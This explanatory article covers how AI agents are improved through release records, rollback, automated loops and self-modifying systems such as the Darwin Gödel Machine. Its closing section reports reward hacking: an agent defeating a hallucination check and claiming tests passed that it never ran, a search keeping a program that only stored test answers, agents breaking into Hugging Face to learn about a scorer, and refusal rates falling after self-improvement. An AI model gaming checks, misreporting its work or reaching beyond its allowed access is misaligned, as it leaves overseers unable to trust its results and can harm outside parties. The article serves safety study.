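| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 15, replacing 14 |
| Reason | 46 refunds without a check of the order date |
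| Change | The refund tool requires a lookup first |
| Offline results | Validation: 14 tasks fixed, 4 broken. Test: 6 fixed, 2 broken |
| Known risk | May refuse customers whose order the agent found by email address |
| Owner | The developer who approved the release |
| Trial | Half of customers for four months, unless a limit stops it |
| Stop conditions | Any refund to the wrong customer; 20 failures in the first 100 conversations |
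| Result | Added at the end of the trial |

The reason for the fix is probably the most useful entry in the long run. Chakrabarti found that instruction files grow because people forget what each instruction was for. With the reason recorded, a later developer would know what to test before removing the fix.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

When versions are complete, software can restore the old agent without waiting for a person. LinkedIn's system does this when a new version breaks its safety limits. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests triggers such as an alert about leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool calls. For example, if Fix B confused the refund agent, the logs might show the agent calling the refund tool again after each refusal.

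A rollback can fail too, so developers should rehearse it before the release. Lonkar recommends saving everything needed to restore service, including tool versions, the rules that send customers to each version, and any steps for converting the memory back to its old format. The shop also has to decide what to do with conversations in progress. If it switches agents mid-conversation, the old version might not correctly process commitments the new one has already made, so it may be safer to hand those customers to staff.

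Restoring the old agent doesn't reverse what the new one did. If the new agent paid a refund by mistake, the shop has to ask for the money back or accept the loss. If it wrongly told a customer that a refund was coming, the shop has to write to the customer again or honour the promise. Lonkar calls such repairs compensating actions, and recommends identifying irreversible actions before the release and putting stricter controls on them.

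Notes are easier to overlook. Suppose the new version saved a note that customers with faulty goods get a refund whatever the order date. After a rollback, the old version would read the note and could make the same mistake. The shop could restore a copy of the memory from before the trial, but would lose useful notes from the same period, such as one about a courier's delays. If each note carries the version number of the agent that wrote it, the developers can remove the new version's notes and keep the rest. The version numbers in the traces likewise let a proposer skip the faulty version's conversations.

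### How production systems divide the work

In OpenAI's worked example of an improvement loop, software turns traces and feedback into tests, ranks possible changes and writes instructions for Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI suggests starting with a developer approving each code change before it is merged into the main version, and allows more automation as developers come to trust the tests.

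Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* describes a similar arrangement, in which one model reads failed traces and proposes changes, the system scores them, and a developer decides whether to release the highest-scoring one. Data from live use goes to the developer, who decides whether to update the tests. It doesn't feed directly into the next search for changes. Microsoft reports that using a better model to diagnose failures improved results more than any other single change, but gives no figures.

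Microsoft says it requires a developer's approval because some proposed fixes passed the tests and then caused regressions on inputs the tests didn't cover. But a developer may not foresee those regressions either, so a canary release, which tries the new version on part of the traffic first, is probably better protection. When Microsoft described the system, it was still building a way to do this, and each release replaced the live version all at once.

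AgentX automates more of the testing. It groups repeated failures by their error messages, and a repair agent with no access to the acceptance rules proposes a limited change in a separate workspace. The tests include cases the repair agent hasn't seen and cases that worked before. A person approves the change, and the system then checks later runs for the same failure.

| System | Work done by software | Work done by people | Published evidence |
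|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's example | Writes tests, ranks changes, edits code | Approve the code | Five runs on data from a fictional company |
| Microsoft's Foundry | Proposes, scores and ranks changes | Choose the release, update the tests | One worked example, no overall results |
| AgentX | Diagnoses, repairs, tests, watches for repeats | Approve the release | 40 plans before and after one revision |

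Only the AgentX description includes measurements from before and after a change. After the agent revised its instructions for writing plans, the share of first drafts with all the required parts rose from 37.5% to 95.0% (from 15 to 38 of 40). The share of plans that a model judged faithful to their source material rose from 72.5% to 95.0%. However, the agent had based the revision on earlier failures on the same 40 inputs, so these results don't show how well the new instructions work on other inputs. All three descriptions also come from organisations reporting on their own systems, and those organisations have little reason to publish failures.

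### What happens over many releases

A harness can get worse or more expensive even if each change seems sensible. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, with the same model throughout. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice. The average success rate was 30.5%, with no significant trend, but tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The later harnesses had slightly longer prompts and took 18% more turns, each of which resends the whole conversation to the model.

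The success rates of individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute this range to the harness, because the two runs gave the same result on 87.7% of tasks. But the other 12.3% of results changed between runs, which is enough to typically spread the success rates of 35 identical releases over about ten points. Perhaps only part of the 16-point range reflects real differences. The growth in tokens is stronger evidence, since it was large and fairly steady.

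None of the regressions in the study had failed the project's automated checks. Qwen Code had more than 300 tests of whether its software worked, but none that ran the agent on coding tasks or limited its use of tokens. The study therefore shows what can happen without an acceptance test for the agent itself. It covers only one harness and one model, and a harness may also gain features that a bug-fixing benchmark doesn't measure.

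Adding tools can also make agents worse at tasks they could already do. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) added tools, written procedures ("skills") or specialist agents in stages, and retested agents on tasks from earlier stages. Everything the agents needed for the old tasks was still available, and they carried no notes from one stage to the next. The largest relative losses were 5.3% when tools were added, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialist agents. The paper's overview gives higher figures (12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%), so the size of the effect is unclear. The agent with the 34.7% loss also passed only about 4% of tasks with the full set of specialists, so its loss amounts to very few tasks.

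In one of the two environments, Ke and colleagues looked at why agents that had to delegate work failed tasks they had previously solved. The agents had mostly stopped calling specialists they had used before, rather than simply being distracted by irrelevant new ones.

More tools also helped on a set of office tasks. An agent with the full catalogue passed 30.2% of them, compared with 26.0% when it had only the tools that each task was thought to need, although it used almost three times as many tokens. Gains like this can raise the average and hide losses on old tasks. Automatic improvement with GEPA or Meta-Harness didn't reliably solve the problem either. Both improved results on old tasks in one environment as the number of tools grew, but made the agent worse at new tasks in the other. The benchmark never removes a tool, so it doesn't test whether pruning would help.

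Losses can also build up through the acceptance test. Suppose the shop allows each release to be up to three points worse than the one before. Ten releases could then lower the success rate by 30 points without any of them failing the test. Lonkar's remedy is to compare every candidate with a fixed reference version. If the shop later replaces the reference, it has to test the new one against the old one and count any permitted loss. After $K$ replacements, the success rate $Q$ of the current version $A$ satisfies

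$$
Q(A) \ge Q(A_0) - \left(\epsilon + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\right)
$$

where $A_0$ is the original reference, $\epsilon$ is the loss allowed against the current reference and $\rho_k$ is the loss allowed at the $k$th replacement. With $\epsilon$ at three points and four replacements at one point each, the total loss could be at most seven points, however many releases there had been.

This guarantee holds only if the tasks stay comparable and the tests are large enough for each comparison, which could be expensive. Lonkar simulated the full method, including a correction for grader errors, but did not test it on a real agent. With 5,000 tasks for each comparison and another 5,000 for the correction, the method accepted only 53–76% of the good changes, even though each was worth 25 points. The shop could apply the idea more simply by keeping version 14 and running it beside every tenth release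 on the same tasks.

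## Agents that rewrite their own code

A self-modifying agent can change the procedure that improves it, which stays the same in most of the loops described so far. If the invented refund agent worked this way, it could repair its refund tool and then rewrite the code it had used to make the repair. Researchers hope that a better agent will make better changes, so that each gain helps to produce the next.

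### From proof to tests

The idea of agents that rewrite their own code is older than language models. *Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Gödel machine, which works on its tasks while one part of it, the proof searcher, looks for a proof that some rewrite would help. The machine can rewrite the proof searcher too. It can also replace its utility function, its initial measure of success, but only after proving that the replacement is useful according to the current one, so a rewrite that only raises the scores would not qualify.

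Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for an agent built on a language model. To prove that Fix B helps the invented shop, the developers would need to describe exactly how the model reacts when the refund tool refuses a payment and what next month's customers will write. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running software tests, which seems helpful but may confuse an agent if it was optimised for a different setup. A Gödel machine makes only changes it can prove useful, so in this setting it would probably never change.

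Later systems therefore test each change instead of requiring a proof that it helps. This makes self-modification practical, but a test covers only a sample of tasks, so it can't give the guarantee that a proof would give for every future task that fits the proof's assumptions.

### Early self-modifying agents

STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer, 2024) starts with an improver, a program that uses a language model to improve other programs. STOP scores the improver by the quality of the programs it produces, and uses that score to update the improver itself.

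Gödel Agent, from the same year, is a single program that both does its tasks and modifies itself. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the program reads its code, measures its performance, rewrites part of the code and calls itself again. It makes the changes by "monkey patching", or replacing functions while the program is running. It can therefore replace the routine that chooses the next change before using that routine again. However, a bad patch can break the program that would have to repair it.

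The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA, 2025) treats the agent as an ordinary software project. It tests its versions on benchmarks and has the best one write the next. One of that version's sub-agents studies the earlier versions and proposes an improvement, and another writes the code. Because SICA always builds on the best version so far, it can get stuck refining one idea, as a prompt search can. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which appeared a month later, was designed to avoid this.

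### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), published in 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, begins with a simple coding agent. The agent has one tool for running commands and another that can view or overwrite a file, but only the whole file at once. Each round has six steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks one of the agents in its archive.
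2. **Read its logs.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the trace of a benchmark task that the parent failed, together with its attempted fix and the hidden tests.
3. **Propose a feature.** The same model chooses one improvement that should help on any software project, and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
4. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
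5. **Test in stages.** The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.
6. **Archive.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Like the invented shop's loop, this one starts from logged failures. The two differ in who writes the edit and in how much it must achieve to be kept. The shop keeps a version only if the acceptance test shows it is good enough to replace the current one, while the DGM keeps almost every version that works and uses the scores to decide how often to build on each. The DGM's rules for choosing parents and keeping children, its graders, and its instructions for the diagnosis all stay fixed.

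For an agent with score $\alpha_i$ (the share of tasks it solved) and $n_i$ working children, the chance of becoming the next parent is

$$
p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad
w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}
$$

The first factor in $w_i$ rises with the score, most steeply around 50%. The second falls with each working child, so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same agent. Suppose the archive holds only two agents:

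| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Working children | 4 | 0 |
| Factor for the score | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| Factor for the children | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Weight | 0.100 | 0.119 |
| Chance of selection | 46% | 54% |

If neither agent had children, the system would choose A 81% of the time. A remains the more likely choice until it has its fourth child, when B becomes more likely. The formula counts only children that work, so an agent that mostly produces broken code remains about as likely to be chosen as before.

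Every agent that still fails some tasks keeps some chance of selection, however low its score. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their own parents. A rule that kept only agents with higher scores than their parents would have discarded both. Developers can keep weaker versions during a search because no customer talks to them.

### What the machine gained

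Zhang and colleagues ran the system until it had produced 80 new agents on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot (a set of programming exercises in several languages). On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best agent 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

The best agents could view part of a file and replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. Programmers would recognise these as sensible features, and the starting agent was weak largely because it lacked them.

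On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had not used, the best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. The starting agent did equally well on those tasks and the full benchmark, so the best agent's drop probably comes from choosing it from many agents tested on the same 50 tasks. There was no such check for SWE-bench, where the result comes from at most 200 tasks that also guided the search. That benchmark has many flawed tests, and o1 saw the hidden tests for the failures it diagnosed. However, Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of code written for particular tests, and a gain of 30 points is far too large to be luck alone.

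To find out which parts of the method mattered, they changed one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive seems to matter most. Without it, one poor edit hampers every later edit, and the system gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. Self-modification matters less. When the starting agent wrote every edit, so that the improver never got better, the search still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot.

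Even the remaining gap may not be due to self-modification alone, because the versions had unequal budgets. One run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 for the full system and about $10,000 for the version with a frozen improver. For the same money, the frozen version could have run for about twice as many rounds, although its gains had already begun to shrink. Chance is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

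A SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. About half of the 80 agents worked well enough to be tested on that many, so those tests would have cost roughly $14,000 in total. On Polyglot, 60 tasks cost about $5 because the tasks are simpler and a cheaper model attempted them.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the best agents with other models and on the other benchmark:

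| Search | New setting | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Same benchmark, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| | Same benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Same benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| | Same benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

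Only the agent from the SWE-bench search transferred well, although all six results are presented as evidence that the gains are general. With a different model, the Polyglot agent's advantage on Polyglot shrank to about three tasks out of 225. One possible reason is that SWE-bench tasks often involve changes to several existing files, so the search had to find better editing tools, which help with almost any task. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing a single file from scratch.

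Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments. In later work on a successor system, a starting agent with GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, solved 53.2% of SWE-bench Verified before any self-modification, more than the DGM reached after two weeks. The comparisons between versions are therefore more useful today than the scores. A current model might write better edits but would also leave fewer failures for a better harness to fix, so it is hard to predict how it would change those comparisons.

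### Does a better coder make a better improver?

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent which scores higher on coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, because changing an agent's code is a coding task. One result supports this. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote every edit, so better coders were apparently less likely to break this ability in the agents they created.

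But improving an agent also means deciding what to change, and here o1 made that decision in every round, so an agent's coding skill could affect only how well it carried out o1's request. On Polyglot, the link between an agent's score and its skill at editing is weaker still, because o3-mini attempted the exercises while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits. Each agent passed its harness on to its children, but not the skill of its model.

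Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They ran the DGM, SICA and their own system. After each search finished, they compared the measure it had used to judge each agent with the best score among that agent's descendants.

| Measure used to judge an agent | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.27 |
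| Its own score (DGM) | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Results of its descendants (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the measure predicted the best descendant's score perfectly, and 0 would mean it did not help predict that score. Even at 0.44, an agent's own score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' performance.

Some of this weakness comes from the way a search tree grows. The starting agent usually has one of the lowest scores, but every later agent descends from it, so its best descendant is the best agent in the search. Other early agents also tend to have low scores and many descendants. This lowers the correlation even if coding skill helps with self-improvement. A fairer test would give every agent the same number of attempts at producing a child and compare the results. The third measure also has an advantage over the other two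 because it already includes the results of some descendants. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant so that its score wouldn't be used to predict itself.

The results still show that a search needs a better guide than an agent's own score, but they don't show that coding skill is irrelevant.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) around such a measure. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a *clade*, a term associated with Julian Huxley. HGM rates each agent by the pass rate of its whole clade:

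$$
\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}
$$

CMP stands for clade-level metaproductivity, meaning how good an agent's line of descent can be expected to become. Suppose two agents each have three children, and every agent has attempted 60 tasks:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the agent itself | 30 | 20 |
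| Passed by its children | 20, 22 and 18 | 28, 32 and 34 |
| Passed by the whole clade | 90 of 240 (37.5%) | 114 of 240 (47.5%) |

The DGM would choose C about three times as often as D, because C's own score is higher and both have three children. HGM would favour D, whose children keep scoring higher than D did. A new agent has no descendants, so HGM starts with the agent's own score.

HGM chooses agents by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random pass rate from the range that fits the clade's results so far, then picks the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so it sometimes produces the highest draw even if its pass rate so far is lower, and HGM keeps exploring. As the budget runs out, HGM narrows the ranges and picks mostly from the clades with the best results.

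It also separates testing from creating new agents. The DGM puts every new agent that works through a fixed batch of tests, even if it fails the first nine in a row. HGM runs one test at a time and can switch to a more promising agent after any of them. It creates a new agent whenever

$$
N^{0.6} \ge \text{the number of agents so far}
$$

where $N$ is the number of tests it has run. After 100 tests it has about 16 agents, and after 800 about 55, so the average number of tests per agent rises from about six to about 15. At the end, it returns the agent with the best cautious estimate of its pass rate, so that a couple of lucky passes can't beat a long record.

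Wang and colleagues gave each system the same starting agent and up to 800 test runs per benchmark:

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Stopped by errors | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM leads the DGM by about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. It saves a lot of time, but some of the saving comes from scheduling, since HGM starts a new job as soon as a processor is free. CPU-hours don't include the price of the model calls, which is probably the larger expense.

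In a larger search, with 8,000 test runs on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised the score of its agent with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used, the same agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting version and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a human-built harness, with the same model. Wang and colleagues call their agent "human-level" because, with GPT-5, it matched the best verified entry on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard in September 2025. The margin on the unused tasks was one task, and the leaderboard entry used a different model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

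The HGM paper also proves that a system that knew the true CMP of every agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests can be repeated under the same conditions, and that finding proofs uses no resources. HGM only estimates CMP from a limited number of tests, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Learning from more than one trace

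HGM improves the choice of parent, but each edit is still based on a single failed trace. In the invented shop, a refund of the wrong amount might come from the lookup tool, faulty arithmetic or a mix-up of currencies. A second wrong refund, on another order in euros, would suggest that the currency mix-up was the cause. So would a trace from a different version of the agent that had handled the same order correctly.

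Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, added both kinds of comparison to HGM's search in August 2026. Their system, MGM, has three ways of editing an agent:

- **Clonal mutation** uses one failed trace, as the DGM and HGM do.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** uses two traces of the same agent on different tasks, at least one of them a failure. The agent looks for a pattern that explains both.
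- **Cross-lineage hybridization** uses the traces of two agents from different branches on the same task. If one of them solved it, the other studies how and writes its own version of the same behaviour. It doesn't copy the code.

The comparisons need no extra test runs because the archive already holds the traces. When choosing test tasks, though, MGM is more likely to pick ones that some agent has already failed, so that agents from different branches attempt the same tasks.

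Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. An agent has $L$ parts, of which $d$ are faulty, and each task depends on $k$ parts that all have to work. The chance of success is then

$$
\left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k
$$

With 20 parts, four of them faulty, and three parts per task, the chance that a task uses no faulty part is $0.8^3$, or about 51%. When one task fails, any of its three parts could be at fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only one part with the first, the shared part must be the faulty one. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons raise the chance of repairing a real fault, but they assume that the comparison is sound. If the two tasks failed for different reasons, the shared part might be fine. Liu and colleagues also set the size of the advantage by hand in their simulations, which therefore show how the advantage would build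 up over a search, not how large it is in practice.

Liu and colleagues report that MGM raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same harness with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 96.9%. However, one of the scores in the main comparison comes from a set of 60 tasks and the others from all 225. The starting score may be the one from the smaller set, because no single run on 225 tasks can produce 50.8% (114 passes give 50.7% and 115 give 51.1%). If so, 42.5 points is only a rough measure of the gain. Liu and colleagues also note that the small model beat GPT-5, but they took GPT-5's score from a public leaderboard, so the comparison is between whole systems rather than models.

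### Making the improver editable

All these systems improve coding agents. An agent that reviews refund requests could become much better at its job without getting better at editing code, so its scores would be weak evidence of its skill as an improver. *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al., March 2026), which has the same lead author as the DGM paper, therefore makes the improver editable.

A *hyperagent* is a single program made up of a task agent and a meta agent. Both start simple. The first task agent makes a single call to a model. The first meta agent receives little more than the location of earlier results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to change any part of the code. The system keeps an archive and chooses parents much as the DGM does. The model, the tasks, the graders and the number of rounds stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents, except in a preliminary experiment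 that lets the rule change.

This freedom brought no clear benefit on coding. Over five runs, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The DGM, which has a handwritten diagnosis step, improved from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested two other kinds of task. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search, the robot had to walk, but in the final test the agent had to write a new function that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

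| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| DGM with its original instructions | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM with instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from zero to 0.71 on reviewing papers overstates how much the agent improved at judging them. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a human-designed reviewing agent scored 0.63.

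Hyperagents did significantly better than the DGM with its original instructions, but not significantly better than the DGM with instructions adapted by hand. The editable improver therefore seems to have usefully replaced the manual work of adapting the system to each new job, but there is little evidence that it did that work better than a person.

Among other things, the meta agents wrote themselves a program that recorded each version's scores and calculated whether the trend was up or down. They also began to keep notes. In one, they wrote that a version with 63% accuracy on papers rejected too many, that another was better balanced at 61%, and that the next step should combine them. They later noted that a change had gone too far, with the agent now accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy down to 52%. The agent then tightened its criteria for rejection.

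### How to tell whether the improver has improved

A rising task score can't show that the improver is getting better, because a fixed improver can also raise the score round after round. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the improver separately. They freeze a meta agent $M$, give it a starting task agent $A_0$ and let it produce up to $k$ new ones. If $A_k^*$ is the one that does best on the validation tasks and $S$ is the score on the test tasks, then

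$$
\text{imp@}k(M) = S(A_k^*) - S(A_0)
$$

They took hyperagents from the searches on papers and robots and gave them a new job, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. To find out which half of the program mattered, they carried over one half, both or neither:

| Parts from the earlier searches | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
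| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

The experienced meta agent accounted for nearly all of the gain. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing in the same test. The meta agent was frozen and had never seen the new tasks, so this is good evidence that an improver can get better and apply its skill to a different kind of work.

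It is less clear how much the meta agent had learned. As with the papers, the starting task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. With four possible grades, an agent that guessed in the right format would score about 0.25, so learning to check the output format would be enough to give a meta agent a large head start. Gains were much smaller when the search began with a grader that already worked. After 200 rounds with an experienced meta agent, accuracy on the full set of solutions rose from 0.561 to 0.601.

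The head start also faded when both new and experienced hyperagents could keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds. The experienced ones reached 0.64 and the new ones 0.61, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

A stronger test would start with an agent that already does its job reasonably well. In the invented shop, the developers could take one improver from the start of a long search and another from the end, give both the same refund agent, model, failed traces and budget, and test the resulting agents on new conversations. If the later improver produced better agents, the search would have made the improver better. To show that the process speeds up, the developers would also have to test improvers from several points in the search and find that the gains per round kept growing.

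Researchers comparing two improvers would have to repeat each search, because results vary between runs of the same improver. If results varied as much as in the DGM's three Polyglot runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, they would need about six searches with each improver to detect a four-point difference reliably, and about 21 to detect a two-point difference. At the DGM's cost of about $22,000 per search on SWE-bench, the 12 searches needed to detect a four-point difference would cost about $264,000.

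## Gamed scores, lost safeguards and what the agent must not edit

An improvement loop keeps whatever raises the score. The score may rise because the agent does its job better, because the test runs were lucky, or because the agent has found a way to score well without doing the job, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Luck tends to disappear when developers rerun the tests, but an exploit works every time, and it may also work on new tasks if the same grader marks them. The protections against chance and overfitting described earlier can therefore miss it.

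### How a loop comes to exploit its score

In the invented shop, the tests for expired orders accept either a refusal or a handover to staff. Suppose a prompt optimiser adds the sentence "If you have any doubt about a refund, hand the customer to a colleague." The agent then hands over almost everyone with an old order and passes nearly all the tests built from the 46 date failures. It still doesn't check dates, so staff have to do its work. This happens even though nobody intended it and the optimiser could edit only the prompt.

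A loop can therefore exploit the score even when the agent doesn't rewrite itself. What the loop can edit affects which exploits are possible. A prompt optimiser might find a tone that raises a model judge's scores, and a coding agent might write code that works only for the tests.

A search can select an exploit even when exploits are rare. Suppose one candidate in 50 exploits the grader and outscores every legitimate candidate. A search that generates four candidates in each of 20 rounds then has about an 80% chance of producing at least one exploit ($1 - 0.98^{80} \approx 0.80$), and it will keep one if it always selects the highest score.

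### The gap between visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests can overstate the quality of a program. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run the visible tests as often as they liked while they worked, but never saw the hidden ones. Each visible test covers one feature, and each hidden test combines several. The written specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

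$$
\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}
$$

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was about 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. Gaps were larger for weaker models and longer programs. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

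In one run, the agent's task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a computer. The search selected versions by their score on the visible tests, so it discarded a real compiler in favour of a program that only stored the expected answers to those tests. The real compiler, which the agent produced first, had 7,900 lines and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program chosen over it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

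Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it couldn't handle several kinds of operation in a single query. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, which seems too broad, because the hidden tests are harder and an agent that honestly tried and fell short would also score lower on them.

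The researchers' follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to nine, which suggests the agent had mainly lacked the right tests. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. The gap is therefore better evidence of how much visible tests overstate quality than of how often agents cheat. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

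The invented shop could have the same problem, because it built its tests from failures that each had one main cause. An agent might pass every date test and every currency test but mishandle an expired order in euros. Some of the hidden tests should therefore combine conditions that the visible ones cover separately.

### A perfect score with the fault still there

Zhang and colleagues found a clearer case of gaming when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own coding agent. When the context was very long, the agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result instead of calling the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

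Each version of the agent was scored on three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, it could earn up to one point if an automatic check found no made-up tool results, and up to one more for really using its tools throughout. During 150 rounds, one version reached an average of 1.67 legitimately, through changes such as removing made-up results from its output. Another reached the maximum of 2.0 after two modifications, but it did so by defeating the check without fixing the fault, despite an instruction not to alter what the check relied on.

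The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent. They report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible, but give no counts. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the check relied on logs that the agent's own code produced. This is another reason for the invented shop to grade refunds by its payment records.

Agents may also look for information about how they are scored. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to understand the scorer, according to the research nonprofit METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

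### Losing safe behaviour that nobody measured

A change can also raise the score through real improvement and still do damage elsewhere. Tests built from logs can easily miss behaviour that has never gone wrong. Suppose a new note makes the refund agent more willing to tell callers where another customer lives. None of the shop's 400 tests would fail, because they come from logged conversations about refunds. Few people had asked for an address, and the agent had always refused.

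Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents behave less safely as they improve. Two of their experiments left the model's weights unchanged. In one, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. In the other, a search program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving the sequence of model calls that an agent used for short programming exercises. Neither process involved harmful tasks. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful code, and repeated the test with a short safety instruction.

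| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved strategies | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| | Complied successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of model calls | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| | Complied successfully | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

For the saved strategies, the added instruction to treat memories as references and make its own decision helped the agent but didn't restore its original behaviour. The experiment compared an agent with saved strategies to one with no memory, so it can't show whether the lessons themselves caused the harm or whether any long text about coding would have had a similar effect.

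The second agent's new procedure made three independent attempts at a task and combined them into one answer. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to choose the more detailed attempt, which was often more dangerous when the request was harmful. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents also made several attempts and chose among them, so a loop that only searches for better code can easily produce this kind of feature.

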